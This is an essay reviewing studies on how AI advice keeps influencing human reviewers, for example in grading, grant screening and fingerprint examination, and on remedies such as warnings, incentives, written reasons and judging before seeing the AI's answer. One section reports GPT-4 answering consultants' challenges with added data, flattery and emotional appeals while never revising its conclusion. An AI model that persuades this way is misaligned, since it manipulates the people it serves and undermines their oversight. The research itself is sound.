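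The teachers did not trust AI in general. According to Dolan, they rated it below a human colleague on fairness, competence and accountability, and most did not want to use it. But teachers who saw the harsh grade credited the AI with ability and a sense of responsibility, and these two ratings accounted for more than half of the label's effect. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness as competence. The decision could also have partly caused the ratings, because a teacher who has left a low grade in place has a motive to believe that the grader was competent.

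Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or felt confident with technology were the least likely to correct the AI's harsh grade. Beck and colleagues similarly found that people with favorable views of AI missed more of its errors, although feeling confident with technology isn't the same as approving of AI.

The experiment didn't measure any of the degrees of rejection separately. Distrusting AI in general is different from disbelieving a particular score, and the fairness gap combines teachers who kept the AI's 5 with teachers who raised it to less than 8. The second group is in the same position as the grant reviewer. A teacher who changes the 5 to a 7 has overruled the AI, but she might have given an 8 if she had never seen its score.

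Comparing the two labels shows how much more a harsh score sways teachers when they think it comes from an AI. It can't show how much the score sways them in total, because a wrong score from a colleague may sway them too. To measure the total effect, the researchers would have needed a group who graded the work without seeing any score, since some teachers would have given it a 7 anyway.

The checklist also made the right grade fairly easy to work out, which is not the case for most real assignments. Without a checklist, teachers might rely more on the AI's score because they are less sure of their own, or they might expect the AI's score to be unreliable and judge the work themselves.

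### Explanations that made overrides rarer

A study of proposal screening also found that negative AI advice had an unusual effect, in this case because of the explanations that came with it. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. They asked 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, to decide which health equity proposals should go on to the next round. There were 48 proposals in all, and evaluators had two and a half minutes for each decision.

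The evaluators worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass or fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same recommendations and a short written rationale for each. Some criteria were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and others were matters of opinion, such as whether a proposal was worth an outside reviewer's time. The table shows the share of proposals the evaluators passed.

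| GPT-4's recommendation | Evaluators alone | With the recommendation | With the recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail, on factual criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail, on matters of opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The rationale made a detectable difference only in the bottom row. Evaluators working alone mostly disagreed with GPT-4 on matters of opinion, passing about three-quarters of the proposals it failed. Assuming that nobody who would have agreed with the AI switched to disagreeing, the recommendation alone changed the minds of about 27% of those who would have disagreed (20.3 of 76.3 points), and adding the rationale raised this to about 42%.

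By the same calculation, an AI recommendation to pass without a rationale changed the minds of 47% of those who would have disagreed (10.4 of 22.0 points), so these figures don't show that people generally find an AI's rejections more persuasive than its approvals. Adding a rationale had an extra effect only for rejections.

Part of the shift may have been reasonable. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of its submissions, and the researchers set GPT-4's threshold with that in mind, so it passed 42% of proposals. Evaluators working alone passed 68%. An evaluator who saw GPT-4 reject so many could sensibly have concluded that her own standards were too lenient.

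But the decisions of an independent expert panel give some reason to think that the rationales did harm. The newest account of the results is the abstract of a November 2026 talk by Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, on TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* page. Recommendations alone brought people's screening closer to the panel's decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. People who read the rationales rejected many more proposals that the panel thought should have gone forward.

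An earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that both kinds of AI advice led to better decisions than people made alone. In both versions, the rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations. The panel's opinion is also only a benchmark, since nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded.

The researchers conclude that the rationales suppressed what they call productive overrides, which Wright (2026) explains in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* as cases where a person recognizes that a recommendation is flawed and rightly doesn't follow it. The researchers think people read the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal, and the nurse scheduling study interprets its eye-tracking results the same way. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026)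 reports a similar result from another experiment, where written explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions somewhat more without making their decisions much more accurate.

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in most of their sessions. When evaluators had a rationale, those who clicked more were more likely to override a rejection on factual grounds. They may have found evidence against the AI because they looked further, or they may have disagreed first and then looked for support.

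The evaluators who overrode GPT-4's recommendation did not say whether they thought it was wrong. They saw the recommendation from the start and recorded no judgment of their own first, and a choice between pass and fail can't reveal a partial shift in judgment. The experiment therefore shows that a rationale can keep people from rejecting advice, which is a form of over-reliance, but not how much the advice influences those who do reject it. Several evaluators said afterwards that they would have preferred to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

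### When a challenge brings more persuasion

Unlike a fixed grade or label, a chatbot can produce new arguments after a reviewer rejects its suggestion. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants by Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, which may be the larger group that the 72 came from.

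When consultants questioned GPT-4's answer, it typically defended the answer instead of reconsidering it. It first added statistics and other information that supported its conclusion. If a consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be more careful, but kept the conclusion. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to the consultant's feelings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also mentions that GPT-4 supplied large volumes of data and analysis that the consultants had not asked for.

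In a conversation like this, a person who rejects an answer is still exposed to it. Suppose the grant reviewer tells the assistant that the applicants never ran the pilot study. The assistant apologizes, calls the mistake minor, and adds that the team has published widely and that the budget is modest. Both points may be true, but neither has anything to do with the error, and the reviewer now has two more reasons to give the application a 9. If she refutes one, the assistant may give her two more.

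How much these new points should influence her depends on how the assistant chose them. If it would have defended a 3 just as readily, with two true points against the application, she learns almost nothing from its finding support for a 9. The points themselves may still matter, but they are one-sided, and she would have to look for points against the application herself. Research on belief perseverance suggests that people aren't good at this.

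Questioning an AI can also expose its mistakes. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants found errors this way when they caught the chatbot contradicting itself. The consultants had less chance to catch contradictions, because GPT-4's conclusion stayed the same throughout.

The study has serious limits as evidence about whether rejected suggestions still sway people. The published accounts describe what GPT-4 wrote but don't report how much the consultants' judgments changed. Consultants who questioned an answer hadn't necessarily rejected it, since many only asked for clarification or a justification. The link between harder questioning and stronger persuasion is a correlation, and people may have pressed hardest on the answers that GPT-4 was already defending most heavily.

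Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the AI was the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the consultants' task may not have had a correct answer. If several brands were defensible choices, an AI that defended its recommendation may not have been defending a mistake. The model's age also matters because a chatbot's response to a challenge depends on its training, and newer models may concede more readily or argue more skillfully.

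To measure the effect of these replies, researchers could wait until people say the AI's answer is wrong, then randomly assign them either to see its reply or to go straight to their final judgment. Any difference between the two groups' final judgments would be due to the reply. A third group could see a reply that only acknowledges the objection, which would show whether the AI's persuasion matters or people soften their objections simply because the conversation continues.

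## Do warnings, payment for accuracy and written reasons protect reviewers?

Organizations often want their reviewers to see an AI's suggestion, because it saves time and is usually right. They can still warn reviewers about its mistakes, pay them for accurate judgments or make them explain their decisions. Any of these might stop the grant reviewer from accepting the AI's 9, but it is less clear that they would remove the extra point she adds after rejecting it.

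Most research measures only whether people accept bad advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, sorts the outcomes of earlier studies into skepticism, verification and reliance. It has no category for influence that remains after a person rejects the advice, so a remedy can do well on all three measures without reducing that influence.

### Warnings about an AI with one consistent fault

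Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, came closest to measuring both outcomes. They reused their earlier task of classifying tissue images by color. An AI labeled 60 images and mislabeled all ten images of one kind. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. While the AI was on, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the images it got wrong. Once the AI was off, they misclassified 7%, 13% and 19% of images of that kind.

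Stating the error rate seems to work better than stating the accuracy, but the evidence is thin. The only clear difference was between people who read about the errors and people who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI phase. The gap between 13% and 20% could be due to chance, and so could the differences after the AI was turned off.

The students who read nothing about accuracy also gave the best estimate of how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 17%. They guessed 22%, and the other two groups guessed 27% and 35%. So overrating the AI in general doesn't explain why they followed its bad advice. A reviewer can know roughly how often an AI errs and still fail to notice a particular error.

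The second experiment used a vaguer warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read it misclassified about 17% of the critical images with the AI on, compared with 30% for those who did not. Once the AI was off, the figures were about 14% and 28%. This time the warning had a clear effect across the two phases.

The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI.

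| Group | Critical images wrong, first phase | Critical images wrong, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

In this experiment, the warning barely reduced how often people followed wrong advice, and both groups with the AI did far worse than people without it. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the errors people carried into unaided work, because the unwarned group then did clearly worse than people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. That comparison is indirect. The difference between the warned group's 15% and the unwarned group's 24% could be due to chance, and 15% is still more than twice the 6% for people who never had the AI. Stronger evidence is that the informed or warned group carried over fewer errors in all three experiments, by 12, 14 and 9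 percentage points. Some protection therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

Much of that protection probably came from following the AI less, since people who copy fewer wrong labels have less to learn from them. That may not explain all of it, because in the third experiment the warned and unwarned groups followed the AI about equally often, yet the warned group still seemed to repeat the AI's mistake less afterwards. Perhaps the warning made people hold on less firmly to what they had learned from the AI. But none of the experiments tracked the images on which a participant had rejected the AI's label, so they can't show whether a warning reduces the influence of a rejected suggestion. The warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified evenly split images. In the second experiment, people who read the warning labeled 59% of these images in the direction of the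 AI's error, compared with 66% for those who did not.

The warnings didn't make people worse on the images the AI labeled correctly. That is encouraging, but participants could see the right answer for themselves on nearly all of those images. In harder work, a warned reviewer may not know which advice to doubt. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

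### Why the same kind of warning failed elsewhere

Warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased autocomplete assistant, and they only partly protected viewers of deepfakes. One likely reason they worked better in the tissue task is that it had a clear rule, and participants had to pass a practice test on it before they started. When warned, they could look harder and use the rule to find the right answer, which isn't possible for a question like whether the death penalty is wrong.

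The tissue AI's mistakes were also visible. In the second experiment, 82% of unwarned participants said they had noticed errors, and the warning raised this to 93%. By contrast, most people who used the autocomplete assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Someone who hears that an assistant is biased but then sees only sensible sentences may decide that the warning doesn't apply to her.

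This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. It also doesn't account for every failure. Vered and colleagues, whose work Vicente and Matute discuss, told participants about an AI's limitations and said they could contradict it, but people still followed its wrong advice.

Anchoring fits the explanation better. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which explicitly warning people that a number could distort their estimates, and in which direction, made no difference. Someone estimating an unfamiliar quantity has nothing to check the answer against, so she can believe the warning but have no way to act on it. Many of an overseer's scores have this problem. The grant reviewer can check whether a pilot study took place, but not whether an application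 deserves a 5 or a 6.

### Paying people to be right

Payment motivates people to make an effort, but it doesn't show them what to look for. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested payment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated movie. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

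In the last of their five experiments, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in review software.

| Outcome | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Paying people for accuracy doubled the share of correct answers among those who saw the AI's advice. That advice was almost always wrong, so they must have overridden it more often. But they were still right only half as often as people who had no AI, and hardly ever said they didn't know.

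This cost them money. If p is the chance that an answer is right, giving it earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

so it pays to answer only when p is above 50%. Paid participants with the AI were right 14% of the time and wrong 79% of the time, an average loss of 6.5 cents per question. Paid participants without the AI lost less than 1 cent.

Participants may have understood the payment rule. In an earlier experiment that asked about confidence, paid participants with access to the AI were 74% confident in their answers on average, compared with 38% for those without it. The payment gave people a reason to hold back when they were unsure, but the AI had made them more confident, and someone who is 74% confident should answer.

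The missing "I don't know" answers could reflect residual influence. A participant might reject the AI's color for the turtle but still take from it that the question has an answer, and so guess another color instead of saying they don't know. The published rates cover everyone who could see the advice, including those who accepted it, so they don't show how often this happened. Payment clearly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, but its effect on people who had already rejected that advice is unknown.

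The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong, so people gained by ignoring it. The experiments therefore can't show whether payment would also make people reject good advice, which would be its main drawback. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested how far people's willingness to say "I don't know" falls when the AI is usually right.

Other results on payment are mixed. A bonus had no clear effect on the workers who checked an AI's emissions figures. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident, and incentives didn't eliminate this. They also cite older research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors from following an automated aid.

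Payment seems to work best when effort can lead to the answer. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, a prize for the best estimate didn't reduce anchoring. Kruglanski and Freund had found that people anchored less when they were more worried about how others would evaluate them. Mussweiler and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks did. Kruglanski and Freund's participants could work out the right answer from the probabilities they had, whereas Wilson's participants couldn't work out a fact they didn't know, however hard they tried. A bonus might therefore get a reviewer to check whether a citation exists, but not help her judge a score that she can't verify.

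### Giving a reason for each decision

Requiring written reasons makes the effort compulsory. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tried this with students in a university data science course. The students spent 20 minutes writing a data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the others contained deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

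The main comparison involved 129 students. Half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They didn't just become more suspicious of everything, because they accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86% compared with 81%, though that difference could be chance.

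Requiring students to judge the suggestions one at a time didn't have the same benefit as requiring written reasons. In a third group, students could accept the whole list with one choice, and 32% did. Among students who had to judge each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who wrote reasons. Every group saw a note saying that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but students who gave no reasons still accepted about two-thirds of the flawed suggestions.

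Giving reasons takes time, so Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the students benefited from the reasoning or only from slowing down. Excluding those who accepted every suggestion, the typical student spent about five minutes on the eight decisions when giving reasons and about two minutes when not. Students might also have taken the request for reasons as a hint that some suggestions were bad, although that alone wouldn't explain why they still accepted the sound ones.

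Many of the reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. Some gave the same brief reason for every flawed suggestion they rejected.

Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory wrote that it was factually wrong or doubtful. More often, students wrote that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it. Eighteen gave no other reason, so they rejected the theory without disbelieving it. The experiment counts such a rejection as a success, but a student who leaves out a theory because it hurts her case may still believe that it exists and may mention it in an exam.

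Written reasons have helped people resist wrong advice, but Tao and colleagues measured only which suggestions students accepted and did not test whether a suggestion still influenced them after they rejected it. The effect of written reasons after rejection could depend on which decision people have to justify. Someone who has to justify rejecting a suggestion looks for points against it, while someone who has to justify accepting it looks for points in its favor. Research on belief perseverance suggests that she will still believe the points in its favor if she later learns the suggestion was wrong.

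### Looking for reasons against the suggestion

Psychologists call this second exercise considering the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One was on how people interpret new evidence about social issues, and the other was on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite corrected people's biases more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A funder who only asks reviewers to keep an open mind about an AI's scores is giving them the weaker instruction.

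Mussweiler and colleagues tried the method on anchoring. The experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to 60 car mechanics and dealers. He told half of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 German marks and told the other half 5,000. Each expert said whether that figure was too high or too low and then estimated the car's value. Half of the experts also had to give reasons against the figure before estimating.

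| Condition | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The two figures were 2,200 marks apart, so the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Giving reasons removed about two-thirds of the difference.

This is unusually close to the grant reviewer's situation. If a mechanic hears 5,000 from an amateur, says it is too high and then estimates 3,500, he has rejected the figure, but it may still have raised his estimate. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that any of these remedies reduces influence after rejection. It isn't proof, because the experts had to choose between "too high" and "too low", so some may have thought the figure was nearly right. No group estimated the car's value without hearing a figure, so the table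 shows how far apart the two groups' estimates were, but not how far the figures had moved them.

When the experimenter asked the experts for arguments against the figure, he also said that a friend of his thought it was too high, or too low. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the friend's view and not from the experts' own arguments. Among experts who heard 5,000, those who gave more arguments tended to give lower estimates, as expected if the arguments mattered, but the link was weak. Among those who heard 2,800, there was no reliable link.

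A second experiment, which didn't involve a friend, gave less support for written reasons. In it, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after comparing each with a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some first wrote three arguments that the events would happen, some wrote three that they wouldn't, and the rest wrote none. Writing arguments moved people's estimates in the direction they had argued, but the gap between estimates made after seeing 80% and after seeing 20% did not detectably shrink.

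The arguments seem to have offset the number's effect without removing it, and the two effects may differ in size. Suppose that listing reasons against a 9 lowers the grant reviewer's score by one point. She returns to 5 if the 9 had raised her score from 5 to 6, but she drops to 4 if she had ignored the 9. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort an accurate judgment when people wrongly believe they were influenced.

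When people use AI advice, it also matters which opinion they argue against. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) includes a "think the opposite" exercise, meant to correct overconfidence, in which participants imagine that their own first decision was wrong. A reviewer who did this just after rejecting an AI's score would be looking for reasons why the AI was right, which could increase its influence. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people moved less towards the AI's preferred answer when it wrote arguments for both answers, but they did not become clearly more accurate overall. Nobody seems to have asked people to list their own reasons against an AI suggestion after rejecting it, and then compared their judgments with those of people who never saw it.

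### The cost of rejecting good advice

Any remedy that makes people reject more suggestions can also make them reject more good ones, which they already do often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right in 75% of trials, and they overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to add a mistake as to remove one.

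Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often participants followed it, but didn't make them better at telling when it was wrong. With one version, they kept 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they kept 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy, a. Let w be the increase in the share of wrong advice that people reject and r the increase in the share of right advice that they reject. If they reach the right answer whenever they reject wrong advice, and a wrong one whenever they reject right advice, their accuracy changes by

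(1 − a)·w − a·r

Written reasons raised the rejection of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, that gain would disappear if people also rejected 2.7 points more of the good suggestions. Tao and colleagues found no such increase, but their sample was too small to rule out one of that size. Half of the suggestions in their study were flawed, which favors any remedy that encourages rejection.

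Giving reasons also took the students roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. If one suggestion in ten were flawed and the effect stayed the same, avoiding one bad suggestion would take about 42 decisions, or a quarter of an hour of extra work. That is little time for a medical report but a lot for autocomplete. People may also resist, since *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that users give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate, even when those designs reduce over-reliance.

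Of the main results in the table, only those from the car experiment bear fairly directly on influence after rejection. Errors people make after the AI is turned off reflect what they learned from the AI as a whole, including from advice they accepted.

| Remedy | Outcome measured | Without it | With it | Cost, including rejection of correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating that 20% of the advice is wrong | Following wrong advice | 29% | 13% | No loss where the AI was right, on easy images |
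| | Errors after the AI is off | 19% | 7% (could be chance) | |
| General warning, second experiment | Following wrong advice | 30% | 17% | Little or no loss where the AI was right, on easy images |
| | Errors after the AI is off | 28% | 14% | |
| General warning, third experiment | Following wrong advice | 35% | 32% (could be chance) | Little or no loss where the AI was right, on easy images |
| | Errors after the AI is off | 24% | 15% (could be chance) | |
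| Payment for accuracy | Right answers despite wrong advice | 7% | 14% | Bonuses; effect on correct advice untested |
| | Saying "I don't know" | 1% | 7% | |
| Written reasons | Accepting flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% | More than twice the time; no detectable loss of sound suggestions |
| Reasons against a figure, car experts | Gap between estimates after a high and a low figure | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | Can overshoot; effect on correct figures untested |

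## Does it help to judge first, or never to see the AI's answer?

Warnings, payment and written reasons are meant to change how the reviewer responds to an AI suggestion she can see. An organization can also control when she sees the suggestion, or whether she sees it at all. The funder could have the grant reviewer score each application before she opens the AI's assessment, let her open the assessment only when she needs help, or hide it and combine her score with the AI's by a fixed rule.

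If she scores first, the AI's 9 can still change her final score, but the funder will have a record of the 5 she gave before seeing it. If she opens the AI's assessment only for difficult applications, she judges the rest on her own. If she never opens it, it can't sway her, but she also can't use it to catch things she missed.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements from three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In each case, the statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI also rated each case. Its first two ratings were correct, but its third was the opposite of the one the statements supported. The researchers randomly assigned participants to judge the cases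 either before or after seeing the AI's ratings.

In the third case, 66% of the people who hadn't yet seen the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who had. The people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating, and only 43% of their final answers were right. Among people who saw the AI's rating from the start, 34% were right when they confirmed or changed it, which is not reliably different from 43%.

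Few of the 74 people who judged first accepted the AI's rating. Only 10 ended up agreeing with it and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Those who chose "medium" overruled the AI but did not give the answer that the statements supported, which is how residual influence would appear on a three-point scale. Some of them had probably chosen "medium" before they saw the AI's rating, since 25 of the 74 were wrong at that stage. No group judged the cases twice without the AI, so some people might have changed their answers just because they were asked again. But accuracy fell by 23 percentage points within minutes, and being asked again is unlikely to explain a drop that large.

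In a second experiment, people who judged before seeing the AI's answers made better first judgments, but their final judgments were not detectably better. The 260 participants rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, and the AI was wrong about three of them. When the statements in those three cases pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18 among people who hadn't seen the AI's answer and 28 among people who had. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. About a quarter of the people who saw the AI's answers first followed at least one of the wrong ones, and they may account for much of this difference. Once everyone had seen the AI's answers, 31% of the people who had judged first were right about all three cases, compared with 30% of the others.

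In another experiment, radiologists who judged first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI's.

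Judging first made the radiologists agree with the AI slightly less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings radiologists most readily agree about, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong and 94% when it was right, compared with 62% and 96% for the others. These differences are small for an experiment with 19 people, and overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%.

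The radiologists who judged first probably kept too many of their own mistakes. They still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings at the end. Measured against the majority view of other radiologists, they were right on about 90% of all findings and the AI on about 94%. The AI must therefore have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, or roughly 7.5 of the 11 percentage points.

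A recorded judgment can therefore act as an anchor too. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) write that accountants might become attached to a mistaken first estimate. Committing to an answer may also have made the radiologists less likely to doubt it. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had judged first wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% for the others. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 9% and 22%, although some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

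The two experiments differ in many ways that could explain why one group shifted their answers much more than the other. The radiologists had years of experience, while Agudo and colleagues' participants were members of the public. The radiologists' main answer was also either "present" or "absent", which leaves no room for a partial shift. Earlier trials don't settle whether judging first helps. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that it improved predictions slightly, while an earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no difference.

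Recording a judgment first did not take the radiologists extra time. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, though individuals varied widely. However, the radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. They said it had helped with 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its results immediately. If a hospital buys an AI and then adopts this procedure, its radiologists may make little use of the AI.

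The most dependable benefit of judging first is that it leaves a record of the reviewer's initial score. If she writes down a 5, sees the AI's 9 and ends with a 6, the funder can see the change and ask her to explain it. The funder can also use the 5 if it wants a judgment that this AI assessment did not influence.

### Making people wait, or letting them ask

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared judging first with two other ways of making people think before they use AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it.

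The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove from the meals that the AI got wrong. It combines the three designs that encouraged people to think, because the researchers found no reliable difference between them.

| Choice when the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Judge first, wait or ask | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | not applicable |
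| Another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% | not applicable |

When the AI was wrong, these designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Accuracy across all the meals was about the same, at 57% with these designs and 56% when people saw the suggestion immediately. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with these designs, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately.

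The table also shows that people who rejected the AI's suggestion were right less often when it appeared immediately. Only 23% of the answers that differed from the AI's were right (8 of every 35), compared with 51% (27 of every 53) with the other designs. A rejected suggestion may do less harm to accuracy when people have already had time to think. But people chose whether to follow the AI, so those who rejected an immediate suggestion may have been less careful or less skilled than those who rejected a delayed one.

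A delay is easy to add to software, but these results don't show that waiting 30 seconds is enough on its own. Buçinca and colleagues may have had too few participants to detect differences between the designs. People who enjoy demanding thinking seemed to benefit most, but they also liked the delayed designs less, so they may be the first to switch such a feature off if they can.

Showing people the AI's answer only when they ask for it helps because they never see many of its suggestions. However, a reviewer is most likely to ask when she is unsure, and people switch to an AI's answer most readily when they have little confidence in their own. She would see fewer suggestions, but mostly on the applications where they could sway her most. Fogliato and colleagues also mention the possibility of having radiologists later review only the findings where they and the AI disagree. This would spare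 them unnecessary reading, but everything the AI showed them would contradict what they had said.

### How forensic scientists order the evidence

Forensic scientists had a similar problem before AI advisers became common. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clear print from a suspect. If she looks at both at once, she can start to see details in the smudged print that are only in the clear one. This happened after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, when FBI examiners wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. After finding about ten similarities, they began to see further details in the crime scene print that were really features of Mayfield's. The first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points he had originally marked.

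Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist, and his colleagues developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner examines the crime scene print alone and records its distinctive features before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise her description afterwards, but the procedure limits which changes she can make and requires her to document them. An experiment by Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, supports starting with the crime scene print alone. Examiners were more inclined to call a crime scene print suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a print that didn't match it than when they saw it alone, even if the crime scene print was highly unsuitable.

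An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that experts see only information relevant to their task and always begin with the evidence itself. They should then receive the rest in order, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing information. A handwriting expert, for example, reads the disputed document before she sees the suspect's handwriting. Some information, such as a suspect's criminal record, should never reach the expert because it doesn't help her compare two prints. Yet *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) reports that over 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record.

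Under this procedure, the grant reviewer would first read the application, write down its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. She would then see any facts the AI had found, with their sources. She would see the AI's score last, or not at all, because it would bias her the most and tell her the least about the application. She would have to explain any change she made after each step.

The best evidence on how such a procedure works in practice comes from *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014). In the study, 170 fingerprint examiners used software that required them to mark the features of each crime scene print before seeing the other print. Even so, they added or deleted features in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match, and every examiner revised at least some markings.

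Many of these changes were probably improvements, since a second look with a clear print beside it can reveal details that are really there. The examiners also reconsidered some prints they had first judged too poor to identify anyone. When the second print came from the same finger, they identified 26% of these. A strict ban on later changes would have prevented those correct matches.

The one false match in the study shows why the record is useful. The examiner had added almost all of the supposedly matching features after seeing the second print, so a supervisor who compared the two sets of markings would have had good reason to check that case. Ulery and colleagues had no group that worked in a different order, so the study can't show whether the procedure prevented other errors.

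The order of evidence may matter little when later information is very persuasive. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment on deaths from a single gunshot wound, where an autopsy often can't distinguish murder from suicide. Participants relied more on the circumstances of the death than on the autopsy. Those who had first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the circumstances, so the order made no difference. The researchers suggest that order also matters little when the autopsy is clear. If so, controlling the order should help most when the evidence is informative but open to interpretation.

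### When the computer ranks the candidates

Fingerprint examiners also work with computer suggestions, because police databases search for prints that resemble the one from a crime scene and return a list of candidates with the most likely at the top. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted thousands of altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the matching print, which they had placed at or near the top or bottom.

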